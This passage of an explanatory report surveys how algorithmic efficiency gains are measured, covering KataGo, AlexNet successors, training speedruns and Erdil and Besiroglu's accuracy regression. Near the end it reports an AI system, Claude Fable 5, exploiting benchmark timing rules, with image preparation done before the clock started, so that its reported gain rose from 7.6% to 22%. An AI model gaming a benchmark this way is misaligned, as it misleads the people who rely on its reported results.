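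KataGo didn't achieve this by needing more computation during games. It won 239 of 400 games when both programs had 1,600 playouts per move, and 254 of 400 when both had 7.5 seconds per move on the same GPU. (In these programs, a playout is one pass through the search tree and doesn't continue to the end of the game.)

The factor depends on which program KataGo is compared with. KataGo was about 10 times as efficient as Leela Zero, a volunteer project that had trained for several years. That comparison is rougher because bugs hampered Leela Zero's early training, and some of its later training data came from ELF's stronger networks, using computation that Wu did not count. ELF OpenGo and KataGo appeared in the same year, so a halving time calculated from the 50-fold gain would mean little.

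To find out which techniques mattered, Wu ran ablations, which are training runs that leave out one component at a time. Each lasted about two days. In this table, the slowdown is how many times more compute KataGo needed to reach the same rating without the technique:

| Technique | Use | Elo lost without it | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the number of playouts | General | 87 | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts and target pruning | General | 53 | 1.25 |
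| Global pooling | General | 176 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | General | 74 | 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | Go-specific | 190 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and faster endings | Go-specific | 161 | 1.55 |

KataGo varies the number of playouts per search because the network's two tasks have conflicting training needs. Each game has only one winner, so the network needs many games to learn to judge positions, and short searches let KataGo play more games with the same computation. The network needs long searches to learn to choose moves, because a short search rarely improves on the network's first guess. KataGo therefore runs a long search on a quarter of its moves and a short one on the rest. It trains only on the positions with long searches, but it finishes many more games than it would if every search were long.

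With forced playouts, the search gives every move it tries a minimum number of playouts. A good but surprising move may look bad at first, and the search might otherwise abandon it too soon. Most surprising moves are bad, however, and the network shouldn't learn to play them, so target pruning removes the extra playouts from the training data unless the move turned out to be good.

Global pooling gives KataGo's network information about the whole board. Each layer of a network like AlphaZero's uses only a small neighbourhood around each point, so information takes many layers to cross the board. KataGo also calculates averages and maximums over the entire board and feeds them into the local calculations. This helps when a fight in one corner depends on what a player can threaten elsewhere.

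KataGo also learns to predict the opponent's next move. It never uses this prediction in play, but the extra task improves what the network learns from each position.

Predicting ownership and score gives the network more detailed feedback. The result of a game alone doesn't show which part of the board the program misjudged. KataGo also predicts who will own each point at the end and the winning margin, so a mistake about one corner leads to a correction for that corner. Wu expects the same idea to help in other fields where a result depends on several smaller ones, so whether it counts as Go-specific depends partly on how the term is defined.

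The Go-specific inputs give the network information it would otherwise have to learn, such as how close a group is to capture and whether a ladder, a chase that can run across the whole board, works. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. KataGo also saves time by ending games sooner once the result is settled.

The factors for the four general techniques multiply to 3.6, and those for the two Go-specific ones to 2.6. All six multiply to 9.1, which leaves a factor of about 5.5 unexplained. Wu warns that the slowdowns are approximate and would probably differ in a full run. Global pooling and two of the other general techniques had little effect early in training and more later, so they might have mattered more over 19 days than over two.

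Multiplying the factors also assumes that the techniques work independently. Each ablation measures what a technique adds when all the others are present. The product is too small if two techniques can partly replace each other, because leaving out either one does little harm, and too large if they depend on each other.

Part of the missing factor probably comes from differences that the ablations didn't test. KataGo began with a small network and replaced it with larger ones in three steps. The first network took about 1/24 as much computation to run as the last, but every ablation run also started small and grew, so the ablations didn't measure this saving. KataGo also averaged between 225 and 400 playouts per move, compared with ELF OpenGo's 1,600. The ablation for varying playouts compared KataGo with runs that used a fixed number between 100 and 600, so the 1.37 doesn't include the saving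 from using fewer than 1,600.

### Trading training compute for search

A program can become stronger by training longer or by searching more during each game. Jones (2021) measured how much search extra training can replace, using AlphaZero-style programs that play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A program trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search compute. Because training happens once and search happens on every move, the extra training reduces total compute if the program plays enough games.

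Jones also found that ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling, until play was close to perfect. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), this rate was the same on every board size, and Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. Larger boards still took more compute to master. Because the pattern was regular, Jones could predict the results of experiments on larger boards from experiments on small ones, which needed less compute.

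These rates allow a rough division of the 1,446 points between AlphaGo Lee and the 40-day AlphaGo Zero, if they also hold for Go:

- About 160 times as much training compute would add 1,100 points.
- A match machine with one-twelfth as many TPUs would cost about 460 points.
- The net effect of compute would be a gain of 640 points, leaving about 800, or 56%, for better algorithms.

At Jones's rate, 160 times as much training could replace nearly 400 times as much search, far more than the twelvefold reduction in TPUs. The smaller match machine is therefore not by itself evidence of better algorithms. Jones's rate comes from Hex on small boards, which may be a poor guide to Go, and the algorithms' share would be larger if Epoch AI's figure for AlphaGo Lee leaves out self-play.

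### What Elo ratings miss

Playing against itself inflated Pachi's gains. Silver and colleagues note that ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo would also be too high, so they included the results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol and used older programs with known ratings as reference points. AlphaGo Zero's rating still comes only from games against other programs.

A very one-sided match shows that one program is much stronger, but not by how much. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, a score that a program rated 600 Elo points above its opponent would achieve about 4% of the time, and one rated 1,500 points above would achieve nearly every time.

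Elo also assumes that strength is transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C. Superhuman Go programs break this rule because they can lose to unusual strategies that much weaker players can copy. For example, a program might beat a good amateur, who beats a weaker player, who beats the program with one of these strategies. The Elo formula gives the higher-rated side a better chance of winning, so no three ratings can describe all three results.

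This limits what the efficiency factors for Go can measure. KataGo outplayed ELF OpenGo with one-fiftieth of the training compute, but that comparison doesn't show how much compute training a program without such weaknesses would take, or whether more training of the same kind would remove them.

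## AlexNet and the compute needed to match it

The networks in AlphaGo and KataGo are convolutional networks, a design that researchers first developed for recognising images. A computer stores a black-and-white image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A convolutional network slides small filters over this grid, and each filter calculates a weighted sum of the numbers it covers at each position. For example, a 3×3 filter with weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right gives 0 on an evenly lit area and a high value where a dark area meets a bright one to its right, so it detects one kind of edge. The next layer applies its own filters to these results, and after several layers the network can detect a wheel or a face. Because each filter uses the same few weights at every position, the network has far fewer weights to learn than if it had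 separate ones for each pixel.

Most measurements of progress use ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. According to VentureBeat, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li invented it in 2006. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) describes the standard version as having 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images for checking the result. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right label is among its first five guesses.

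### Rerunning a digit reader from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it to see how much modern techniques would improve it. The original 7,291 training images seem to be lost, so he made substitutes by shrinking digits from MNIST, a larger collection. His copy of the old network misread 82 of 2,007 test images, compared with 102 in the 1989 paper. He then added newer techniques one at a time:

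| Network | Passes through the training images | Mistakes on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 design | 23 | 82 |
| + cross-entropy loss | 23 | 87 |
| + AdamW | 23 | 72 |
| + shifted images | 60 | 43 |
| + dropout and ReLU | 80 | 32 |

Cross-entropy loss scores the network on the probability it gives to the right digit. With this change alone, the network memorised the training images perfectly but did slightly worse on new ones. AdamW adjusts the network's weights using a separate step size for each. Shifting the images by up to one pixel gives the network more varied examples, which are harder to memorise. Dropout also makes memorising harder, by switching off a random quarter of the values entering one layer at each training step. ReLU is a simpler formula for a unit's output, and Karpathy found it made little difference on its own.

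Together the changes removed about 60% of the mistakes without new data or a slower network. They needed about 3.5 times as many training passes, so the gain partly depended on more computation. But Karpathy found that more passes barely helped the 1989 design, so the extra training made a substantial difference only with the newer methods.

He also tried a larger training set of 50,000 images. The old methods then made 54 mistakes and the new ones 24, which completes the four numbers that the Shapley formula needs:

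methods' part = ½ (82 − 32) + ½ (54 − 24) = 40

data's part = ½ (82 − 54) + ½ (32 − 24) = 18

Better methods therefore account for 69% of the improvement and more data for 31%. The 31% includes the effect of some extra compute, because training with the old methods took 100 passes through the larger set, which is about 30 times as many training steps as in the original experiment.

Training the original network took three days on a Sun workstation, and Karpathy's laptop did the same work in about 90 seconds. That is roughly 3,000 times as fast, or a doubling of speed every 2.9 years. He expects that a GPU processing all the images together could be another 100 times faster, which would shorten the doubling time to 1.8 years.

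Some newer ideas did not help in such a small network. Karpathy built a miniature vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer. It had about as many weights and operations as the convolutional network but was less accurate. He adds that many other innovations since 1989 matter only in much larger networks, and that he would soon have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

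### How much of AlexNet was new

AlexNet was a much larger convolutional network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered in the 2012 ImageNet competition. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with about 25% for other entrants. This result persuaded many researchers to switch to neural networks, but it is disputable how much of the improvement came from a better algorithm.

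In a 2013 email that Grace reprinted, LeCun wrote that the winners had used his "good old convolutional net trained with backprop (and a few tricks)". Backprop is the standard way to work out how each weight should change. LeCun credited their success to very efficient GPU code, which let them train a network in about a week on a single machine, and to eight months of trying out tricks. He had helped develop the method, so he had an interest in this account. In *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019), he writes more broadly that the available hardware and software tools have greatly influenced progress in neural networks.

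Even if LeCun is right about the causes, how much of the gain is due to algorithms depends on how progress is measured. The GPU code got more operations per second out of the same chips. This gain doesn't show up in a FLOP count, but it would count as a software improvement if progress were measured by running time on a fixed machine, as is usual for SAT solvers. The tricks count as algorithmic progress on both measures if they raised accuracy without adding computation.

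Unlike LeCun, Hernandez and Brown believe that earlier systems would have needed far more compute than AlexNet to reach its accuracy, and that AlexNet was therefore a large algorithmic advance. They did not try to estimate how large. To settle the question, somebody would have to scale up the methods of 2011 until they matched AlexNet's accuracy, and those methods might never reach it.

### Training 16 networks to the same accuracy

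Hernandez and Brown measured progress after AlexNet. They retrained AlexNet and 14 later networks from published code, and got figures for one more, EfficientNet-b0, from its developers. Their copy of AlexNet reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy after 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. They then counted the epochs each of the other networks needed to match or exceed that accuracy. Their target is lower than the competition entry's roughly 85%, probably in part because they tested each network on only one central crop of each image.

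They calculated the compute for each network as follows:

compute = FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs

AlexNet needs 0.77 billion operations to process an image and EfficientNet-b0 needs 0.39 billion. The number of images per epoch is the same for both and cancels out, as does the allowance for adjusting the weights:

efficiency factor = (0.77 × 90) / (0.39 × 4) = 44

In absolute terms, the compute fell from about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to 6 × 10¹⁵. (An appendix to the study gives these figures with the wrong unit, but the amounts on OpenAI's summary page match this calculation.) These are the networks that set a new record for efficiency when they appeared:

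| Network | Date | Epochs | Operations per image (billions) | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

The 44-fold gain from better algorithms means that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. If hardware did improve at that pace, the two gains together made training to AlexNet's level about 480 times cheaper. Algorithms account for 61% of that improvement, measured in doublings.

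Progress was uneven. No network in the study beat GoogLeNet's efficiency for two and a half years, and then four new records in about two years raised the efficiency gain over AlexNet from 4.3 times to 44 times. Many well-known networks never set a record. ResNet-50, one of the most widely used image recognisers, was only 2.2 times as efficient as AlexNet at reaching AlexNet's accuracy, and VGG-11 needed about 40% more compute than AlexNet. Both were designed for higher accuracy, and both ended up well above AlexNet's.

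### Where the savings came from

EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer epochs than AlexNet and half as much computation per epoch. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer epochs than AlexNet but 2.6 times as much computation per image. ShuffleNet v2 needed 4.5 times fewer epochs and 5.5 times less computation per image.

Hernandez and Brown credit five techniques with most of these savings. One of them, batch normalisation, rescales the values inside a network using their average and spread across the images being processed together. This keeps the values in a steady range as the weights change, so the network can learn in larger steps. Its inventors reported a 14-fold cut in the operations needed to train one network to a given accuracy. When Hernandez and Brown tried to train ShuffleNet without it, the network learned nothing, though they suspect more careful starting weights would have helped.

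Residual connections make the early layers of a deep network easier to train. Both ShuffleNet and EfficientNet use these connections, which also made AlphaGo Zero stronger.

Sparsity means leaving out some of the connections between layers. Suppose a layer has 240 values at each point of the image, and the next layer combines all of them into 240 new ones. This takes 240 × 240 = 57,600 multiplications per point. Splitting the values into three groups of 80 and combining them only within each group takes 3 × 80 × 80 = 19,200. ShuffleNet does this and then mixes the groups so information from one can reach the others.

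The right size for a network depends on the target accuracy. ResNet-50 is larger than necessary to match AlexNet's accuracy, and Hernandez and Brown made it 2.1 times as efficient by reducing its depth, width and image resolution, without using any new type of layer.

Architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs, contributed to the design of EfficientNet. EfficientNet-b0 was 1.8 times as efficient as ShuffleNet v2, but this factor covers only the final training run. Including the compute used by the search would make the gain smaller for anyone who trained just one network.

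It is hard to say how much each technique contributed. Hernandez and Brown suggest that sparsity could account for at least a 4.3-fold gain, all of GoogLeNet's improvement, which leaves a factor of 5.8 in ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain for batch normalisation and residual connections. The evidence for the 4.3-fold estimate is thin. GoogLeNet's developers named sparsity as their main inspiration, but their network used more operations per image than AlexNet and saved compute only by learning in fewer epochs. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that they ran few ablations, that researchers have an incentive to stress what is new in their own work, and that gains may combine in hard-to-predict ways.

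### How firm is the factor of 44?

The comparison uses AlexNet's final accuracy as the target, and the last part of training adds very little accuracy. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 epochs, so the final 0.3 points took almost a third of its compute. If its developers had stopped training then, the efficiency factor would have been 30. The later networks pass AlexNet's final accuracy early in their training, while their accuracy is still rising quickly.

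EfficientNet-b0's four epochs came from a modified run. Its developers normally raise the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, gradually over the first five epochs. For this comparison they did so over one. If the longer warm-up had delayed the result by four epochs, the factor would have been 22. The next table shows how much these two choices matter, with halving times calculated over the same seven years:

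| Assumption | Efficiency factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 44 | 15 months |
| AlexNet stops after 62 epochs | 30 | 17 months |
| EfficientNet-b0 takes 8 epochs | 22 | 19 months |
| Both changes | 15 | 21 months |

The halving time changes much less than the factor. Even with both changes, efficiency grew slightly faster than Moore's law.

The learning-rate schedule had a larger effect on some of the other networks. Hernandez and Brown first used a common schedule that cuts the rate to a tenth every 30 epochs. Many networks then reached AlexNet's accuracy in 31 epochs, right after the first cut. When the rate fell smoothly instead, the measured efficiency often rose two- to fourfold, while the final accuracy hardly changed. ShuffleNet v2 took 20 epochs with the smooth schedule. If it had taken 31, its measured efficiency gain would have been 16-fold instead of 25-fold.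 AlexNet kept its original stepped schedule. The smooth schedule was Hernandez and Brown's adjustment, so their measurements include some tuning that the developers of the older networks hadn't done.

Other omissions make the factor of 44 too low. Apart from the schedule, Hernandez and Brown did little to make the newer networks learn quickly at the start, and their copy of AlexNet probably had better starting weights than the original. They also didn't count the savings from using less precise numbers or from running GPUs more efficiently, although the GPU savings arguably aren't algorithmic progress when compute is the measure.

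The factor also leaves out AlexNet's own contribution to efficiency. Hernandez and Brown argue that a new capability may represent a 100-fold gain in efficiency or more. If LeCun's explanation is right, AlexNet's contribution was much smaller than that, because most of its advantage came from faster code and tuning.

Hernandez and Brown also checked a higher target, ResNet-50's 92.9% accuracy, and found that the compute needed to reach it fell 10-fold, halving every 17 months. The amounts of compute on OpenAI's page imply a 23-fold drop for the same two networks, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

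### From 25-fold to 7.5-million-fold

Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold from 2012 to 2018 (300,000 × 25). They used an efficiency factor of 25 because ShuffleNet v2 held the record in 2018 and EfficientNet-b0 did not yet exist.

Of the 22.8 doublings in this total, better algorithms account for 20%, Moore's law for 13%, and bigger budgets and more parallel chips for the rest. Hernandez and Brown were still unsure whether hardware or algorithms had contributed more, because they thought the 25-fold estimate of the gain from algorithms was too low.

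Hernandez and Brown's estimate applies only to the largest training runs of the time, such as AlphaZero and OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. The 300,000-fold growth in compute holds for these runs by definition, but ordinary projects used far less. The factor of 25 comes from image recognition alone. They consider it conservative, partly because they found faster progress in translation.

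The estimate also assumes that the efficiency factor is the same at every scale, which is harder to defend. ShuffleNet v2 matched AlexNet's accuracy with about 10¹⁶ FLOP, whereas the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero used nearly 30 million times as much. The ImageNet measurements can't show whether the factor stays constant over such a range, so the 7.5 million figure is best read as an illustration of how the two trends multiply.

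### Measuring in dollars and seconds

DAWNBench, a contest at Stanford University, recorded how much time and money it took to train a network to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. According to Stanford DAWN, the organisers' first entry cost $2,323.39 in October 2017, and an entry from Google cost $12.60 in September 2018. This is the 184-fold reduction that Hernandez and Brown cite, although they date the cheaper entry to 2017. By March 2020 the lowest cost was $7.43.

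The 184-fold saving in 11 months was larger and faster than the 44-fold saving in seven years, but most of it did not come from better algorithms. The first entry was easy to beat, since the organisers had a cheaper one from the same month that cost $1,112.64. Both used ResNet-152, a larger network than the ResNet-50 in Google's entry. Newer chips, cheaper cloud services and better use of each chip's capacity also lowered the price.

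Google's entries make it possible to separate some of these causes. In March 2018, Google trained ResNet-50 on one of its cloud TPUs in 12 hours and 27 minutes for $82.07. In September, training on the same listed hardware took 2 hours and 45 minutes. The cost fell 6.5-fold because training was 4.5 times as fast and the hourly price fell by a factor of 1.4. The faster training could have come from better algorithms or from software that used the chip more fully, and a FLOP count would have distinguished the two.

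Prices also depend on how the machines are rented. *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018), by the research group fast.ai, puts the price of a three-hour run at $25, while DAWNBench lists what appears to be the same run at $72.40. fast.ai credited its results to modern training techniques rather than the newest or largest computers.

Records for the shortest training time mostly measured how many chips people could use at once. According to NVIDIA, Facebook cut the training time of ResNet-50 from 29 hours to one by using 256 GPUs instead of eight. Facebook used 32 times as many GPUs for a 29-fold speedup, so the total compute hardly changed. NVIDIA also reports that Sony later trained it in 224 seconds with 2,100 newer GPUs.

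According to Synced (2019), researchers at SenseTime and Nanyang Technological University trained AlexNet in 1.5 minutes on 512 GPUs. They processed 1.5 million images a second, or roughly 100 epochs in total, about as many as in Hernandez and Brown's run. The training used almost as much compute as it had when it took a week.

In 2023 NVIDIA reported an 11-second run for ResNet-50 in a round of the MLPerf contest where its entries used up to 3,584 GPUs. MLPerf's closed division requires every entrant to use the same model, in order to compare hardware and software platforms, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. MLCommons, which runs the contest, has since dropped ImageNet classification from it.

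Comparing training methods on the same hardware shows the effect of better algorithms more clearly. MosaicML, a company that sold software for training networks, used eight GPUs to train ResNet-50 7.1 times as fast as a baseline derived from NVIDIA's code, with the same hardware and accuracy. But it was only 1.6 times as fast as another recent recipe, from the developers of PyTorch, a popular software library. As with DAWNBench, the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline.

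### Training records since 2024

The most active records for image training now use CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 images in ten classes, and allow only one GPU. In October 2017 the DAWNBench organisers took three and a half hours to reach 94% accuracy on a P100 GPU. In November 2018 David Page did it in 75 seconds, for six cents, on a newer V100, according to Stanford DAWN. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) introduced a much faster recipe for the A100, a still newer chip.

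Jordan later lowered his time to 2.59 seconds in *cifar10-airbench*, which also gives FLOP counts. A standard training run takes about seven minutes and 32.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to reach 96% accuracy, while his recipe takes 27.3 seconds and 3.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. His recipe needs about a tenth of the compute but runs about 15 times as fast, so it also uses the chip about 1.5 times as efficiently.

His 2.59-second version uses Muon, a method for adjusting weights that spreads each update more evenly over the possible directions of change. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, classifies Muon as a breakthrough because developers of large language models such as Kimi K2 adopted it. Researchers still test variants of Muon on the CIFAR-10 recipe. In *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026), an unoptimised version for convolutional networks took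 4.45 seconds per run, compared with 3.68 for the usual version.

AI systems have set the most recent records. Code from an AI system called Hiverge cut the training time for 94% accuracy to 1.98 seconds. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes how the research group Fulcrum asked three language models to improve on this in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not, but Claude Fable 5 reached 1.828 seconds. Its main idea was progressive resizing, which meant training first on 24×24-pixel images, then on 28×28 and finally at full size.

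Progressive resizing was already common in ImageNet speed contests, where it can save more training time. In *Hybrid Dual-Batch and Cyclic Progressive Learning for Efficient Distributed Training* (2025), adding it cut ResNet-18's training time by 34.8% on ImageNet but by only 10.1% on CIFAR-100, whose images are as small as CIFAR-10's. The smallest ImageNet images in that experiment had 31% as many pixels as the largest, compared with 56% for CIFAR-100.

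On the same type of GPU, the CIFAR-10 record fell from 3.29 seconds in 2024 to 1.828 in 2026, so it did not quite halve. Times fell much faster in a similar contest for language models, where METR reports that training a small model to a fixed level took 45 minutes in May 2024 and 1.43 minutes in March 2026, a 31-fold speedup. The contest uses a fixed set of eight GPUs, according to *Aster* (2026). It probably had more easy improvements left, because it started from ordinary training code, while people had been speeding up CIFAR-10 training since at least 2017.

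Many of the latest gains are small. *Aster* lists three AI systems as contributors to the language-model record, and each improved it by 0.9% to 1.6%. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), AI agents cut the time needed to reach 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 26.36 to 25.15 seconds. They shortened the training from 45 epochs to 42 and adjusted the learning rate, but they also skipped accuracy checks that had no effect on the training.

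With gains of this size, the timing rules matter almost as much as the algorithm. Fable 5's code originally prepared its training images before the clock started, which would have lowered its time from 1.828 to 1.766 seconds. Selecting faster machines of the same type could lower it further, to 1.726 seconds. During the experiment, the automatic timer showed a 22% improvement over Hiverge's code. The improvement was 7.6% after Fulcrum removed the changes that exploited the timing rules and ran the program 200 times.

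## Dividing ImageNet progress among algorithms, compute and data

Hernandez and Brown measured how much the training compute needed to match AlexNet fell, but most research on ImageNet aimed at higher accuracy. AlexNet's top prediction was right for about 63% of the images, compared with about 91% for ViT-e, a very large Google network. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how much better algorithms, more compute and more training images each contributed to such gains. They used published results rather than retraining networks, and fitted an equation that predicts a network's accuracy from its training compute, number of training images and year.

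### The published networks

The dataset contains more than 100 networks and extends a collection that Neil Thompson and colleagues assembled in 2020. Erdil and Besiroglu took at most three of the best networks from each paper. They left out later copies of older networks, because they found the reported accuracy unreliable and the copies may benefit from newer software. They also left out networks designed with architecture search, whose accuracy probably grows differently with compute.

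The two studies use very different evidence. Hernandez and Brown worked mostly with reimplementations of published models, and the 44-fold gain they report is measured up to EfficientNet, whose design came partly from architecture search.

Most papers don't report the total compute used in training, so Erdil and Besiroglu had to estimate it. They either counted operations, as in the earlier example, or started from the hardware:

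compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed the chips actually reach. The compute estimates often use 30% where no better figure was available. At that rate, eight GPUs with a peak speed of 10¹³ FLOP per second each would do about 10¹⁹ FLOP in five days. If they ran at 15%, this estimate would be twice the true figure. The two studies differ even on AlexNet, with 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in this one and about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ for Hernandez and Brown's copy of the network.

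### An equation for accuracy

The equation treats top-1 accuracy as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for compute and one for data:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a₀ + a₁ × (year − 2012) + a₂ × ln(compute)

D = b₀ + b₁ × (year − 2012) + b₂ × ln(data)

C is the effective compute and D the effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. Compute and data are expressed as multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. It flattens out as x grows, so each further increase in C or D adds less accuracy.

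| Coefficient | Meaning | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | Effective compute of AlexNet | 0.889 | 0.584 to 1.920 |
| a₁ | Yearly gain in effective compute from better algorithms | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| a₂ | Gain in effective compute from more actual compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| b₀ | Effective data of AlexNet | 1.783 | 1.194 to 2.315 |
| b₁ | Yearly gain in effective data from better algorithms | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
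| b₂ | Gain in effective data from more training images | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

(The paper labels these intervals 95% in one place and 90% in another.)

For AlexNet, σ(0.889) is 0.709 and σ(1.783) is 0.856. Their product is 0.607, so the equation predicts an accuracy of 61%, close to the actual 63%. A random error term, typically about two percentage points for a network with 80% accuracy, covers such differences.

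Because the two numbers multiply, each one limits how much increasing the other can help. With the methods of 2012 and AlexNet's 1.28 million images, the highest accuracy the equation allows is 85.6%, even with unlimited compute. A training set 100 times as large would raise this maximum to 88.8%.

When C and D are both large, the share of wrong answers is roughly e^(−C) + e^(−D), where the first term shrinks as compute grows and the second as data grows. Erdil and Besiroglu chose this form because it resembles the scaling laws other researchers had found, which predict a neural network's error from its size and training data.

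### From coefficients to a halving time

Better algorithms and more compute both increase C, so the equation can express one in terms of the other. A year of algorithmic progress adds 0.159 to C, while multiplying the compute by k adds 0.154 × ln k. The two are equal when ln k is 0.159 / 0.154, or 1.03, which makes k about 2.8. A year of better algorithms is therefore worth 2.8 times as much compute. The halving time is the number of years that are worth a doubling:

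halving time = ln 2 × a₂ / a₁ = 0.693 × 0.154 / 0.159 = 0.67 years

That is a halving time of about 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu also express the rate as 101% a year. This is a logarithmic rate, meaning that the natural logarithm of effective compute grows by 1.01 a year. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of e^1.01, or about 2.7, each year rather than doubling. The small difference from 2.8 comes from rounding the coefficients. If effective compute only doubled each year, the halving time would be 12 months.

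Their headline figure is nine months rather than eight because it is an average over many fits. They used bootstrapping, drawing 100 random samples from their dataset and fitting the equation to each one. The mean halving time was 8.95 months, with an interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. The slowest fits raise the mean because they lie much further from it than the fastest fits do.

This interval covers very different rates of progress. Over seven years, a halving time of 25.4 months gives a 10-fold gain in efficiency, slightly less than Moore's law would give. The central estimate of 8.95 months gives a 670-fold gain, and a halving time of 3.55 months gives a 13-million-fold gain. The central estimate implies a pace more than twice that of Moore's law, but the data don't rule out one no faster than Moore's law.

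### Compute-augmenting and data-augmenting progress

The equation includes two kinds of algorithmic progress. Compute-augmenting progress, such as ShuffleNet's sparse layers, gets more out of each operation and appears in a₁. Data-augmenting progress, which probably includes Karpathy's shifted digits, gets more out of each training image and appears in b₁.

The regression separates compute-augmenting from data-augmenting progress by comparing how accuracy improved over time in networks with different amounts of compute and data, without looking at individual techniques. It estimates data-augmenting progress at 38% a year, again as a logarithmic rate, or about 1.5 times as much effective data each year. But the interval runs from −47% to 134%, so the true rate could be zero, while the compute-augmenting rate is clearly positive.

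### How the accuracy gains divide

The fitted equation can estimate the combinations that the Shapley formula needs but nobody trained, such as an AlexNet with the compute of a much later network. Take an imaginary network from 2019 that trains on AlexNet's images with 100 times its compute:

| | AlexNet's compute | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2012 | 60.7% | 71.2% |
| Methods of 2019 | 76.8% | 81.7% |

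By the earlier formula, better algorithms contribute 13.3 of the 21 points, or 63%, and compute contributes the rest.

These are some published results for real networks. ResNeXt-101 is a successor to ResNet-50. BiT-L and ViT-e are much larger networks that Google trained on far more images.

| Comparison | Algorithms, total | Compute-augmenting | Data-augmenting | More compute and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
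| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 60% | 5% | 35% |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 65% | 6% | 29% |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 41% | 36% | 5% | 59% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 36% | 6% | 58% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 28% | 6% | 66% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 21% | 4% | 75% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30% | 24% | 6% | 70% |

Compute-augmenting progress contributed at least four times as much as data-augmenting progress in every comparison. Additional images contributed nothing to the gains from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101, because all three models trained on the same number of images. Additional images account for 12% of the gain from AlexNet to BiT-L and 28% of the gain from ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e.

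The shares hardly change if gains are measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) instead of percentage points. Algorithms then account for 40% of the gain from AlexNet to ViT-e and 24% of the gain from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L.

(The paper gives the total gain from AlexNet to ResNet-50 as 23.7 points and to ResNeXt-101 as 24.0. Both must be mistakes, since its other comparisons imply 13.8 and 17.6.)

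Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, summarises the result as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. This split fits the comparisons between AlexNet and the large Google networks fairly well, but not the others. Erdil and Besiroglu add that algorithms mattered more early on and compute mattered more later.

The equation assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate every year, so their share can fall only because compute and data grew faster. The falling share is therefore not evidence that research on algorithms slowed down. The paper's conclusion also describes the shares as a comparison between algorithms and hardware progress, which is inaccurate because the growth in compute includes larger budgets.

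### The choice of target

Erdil and Besiroglu criticise the method of fixing a target accuracy, as Hernandez and Brown did, because the result depends on the target. If the target is easy, an old network can reach it with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter less. If it is hard, the old network might need an enormous amount of compute, and almost all of the progress appears to come from algorithms. They give these halving times for different targets:

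| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

They conclude that the halving time can vary by a factor of ten, but this depends entirely on the last row. Between 60% and 84%, it changes by less than a third.

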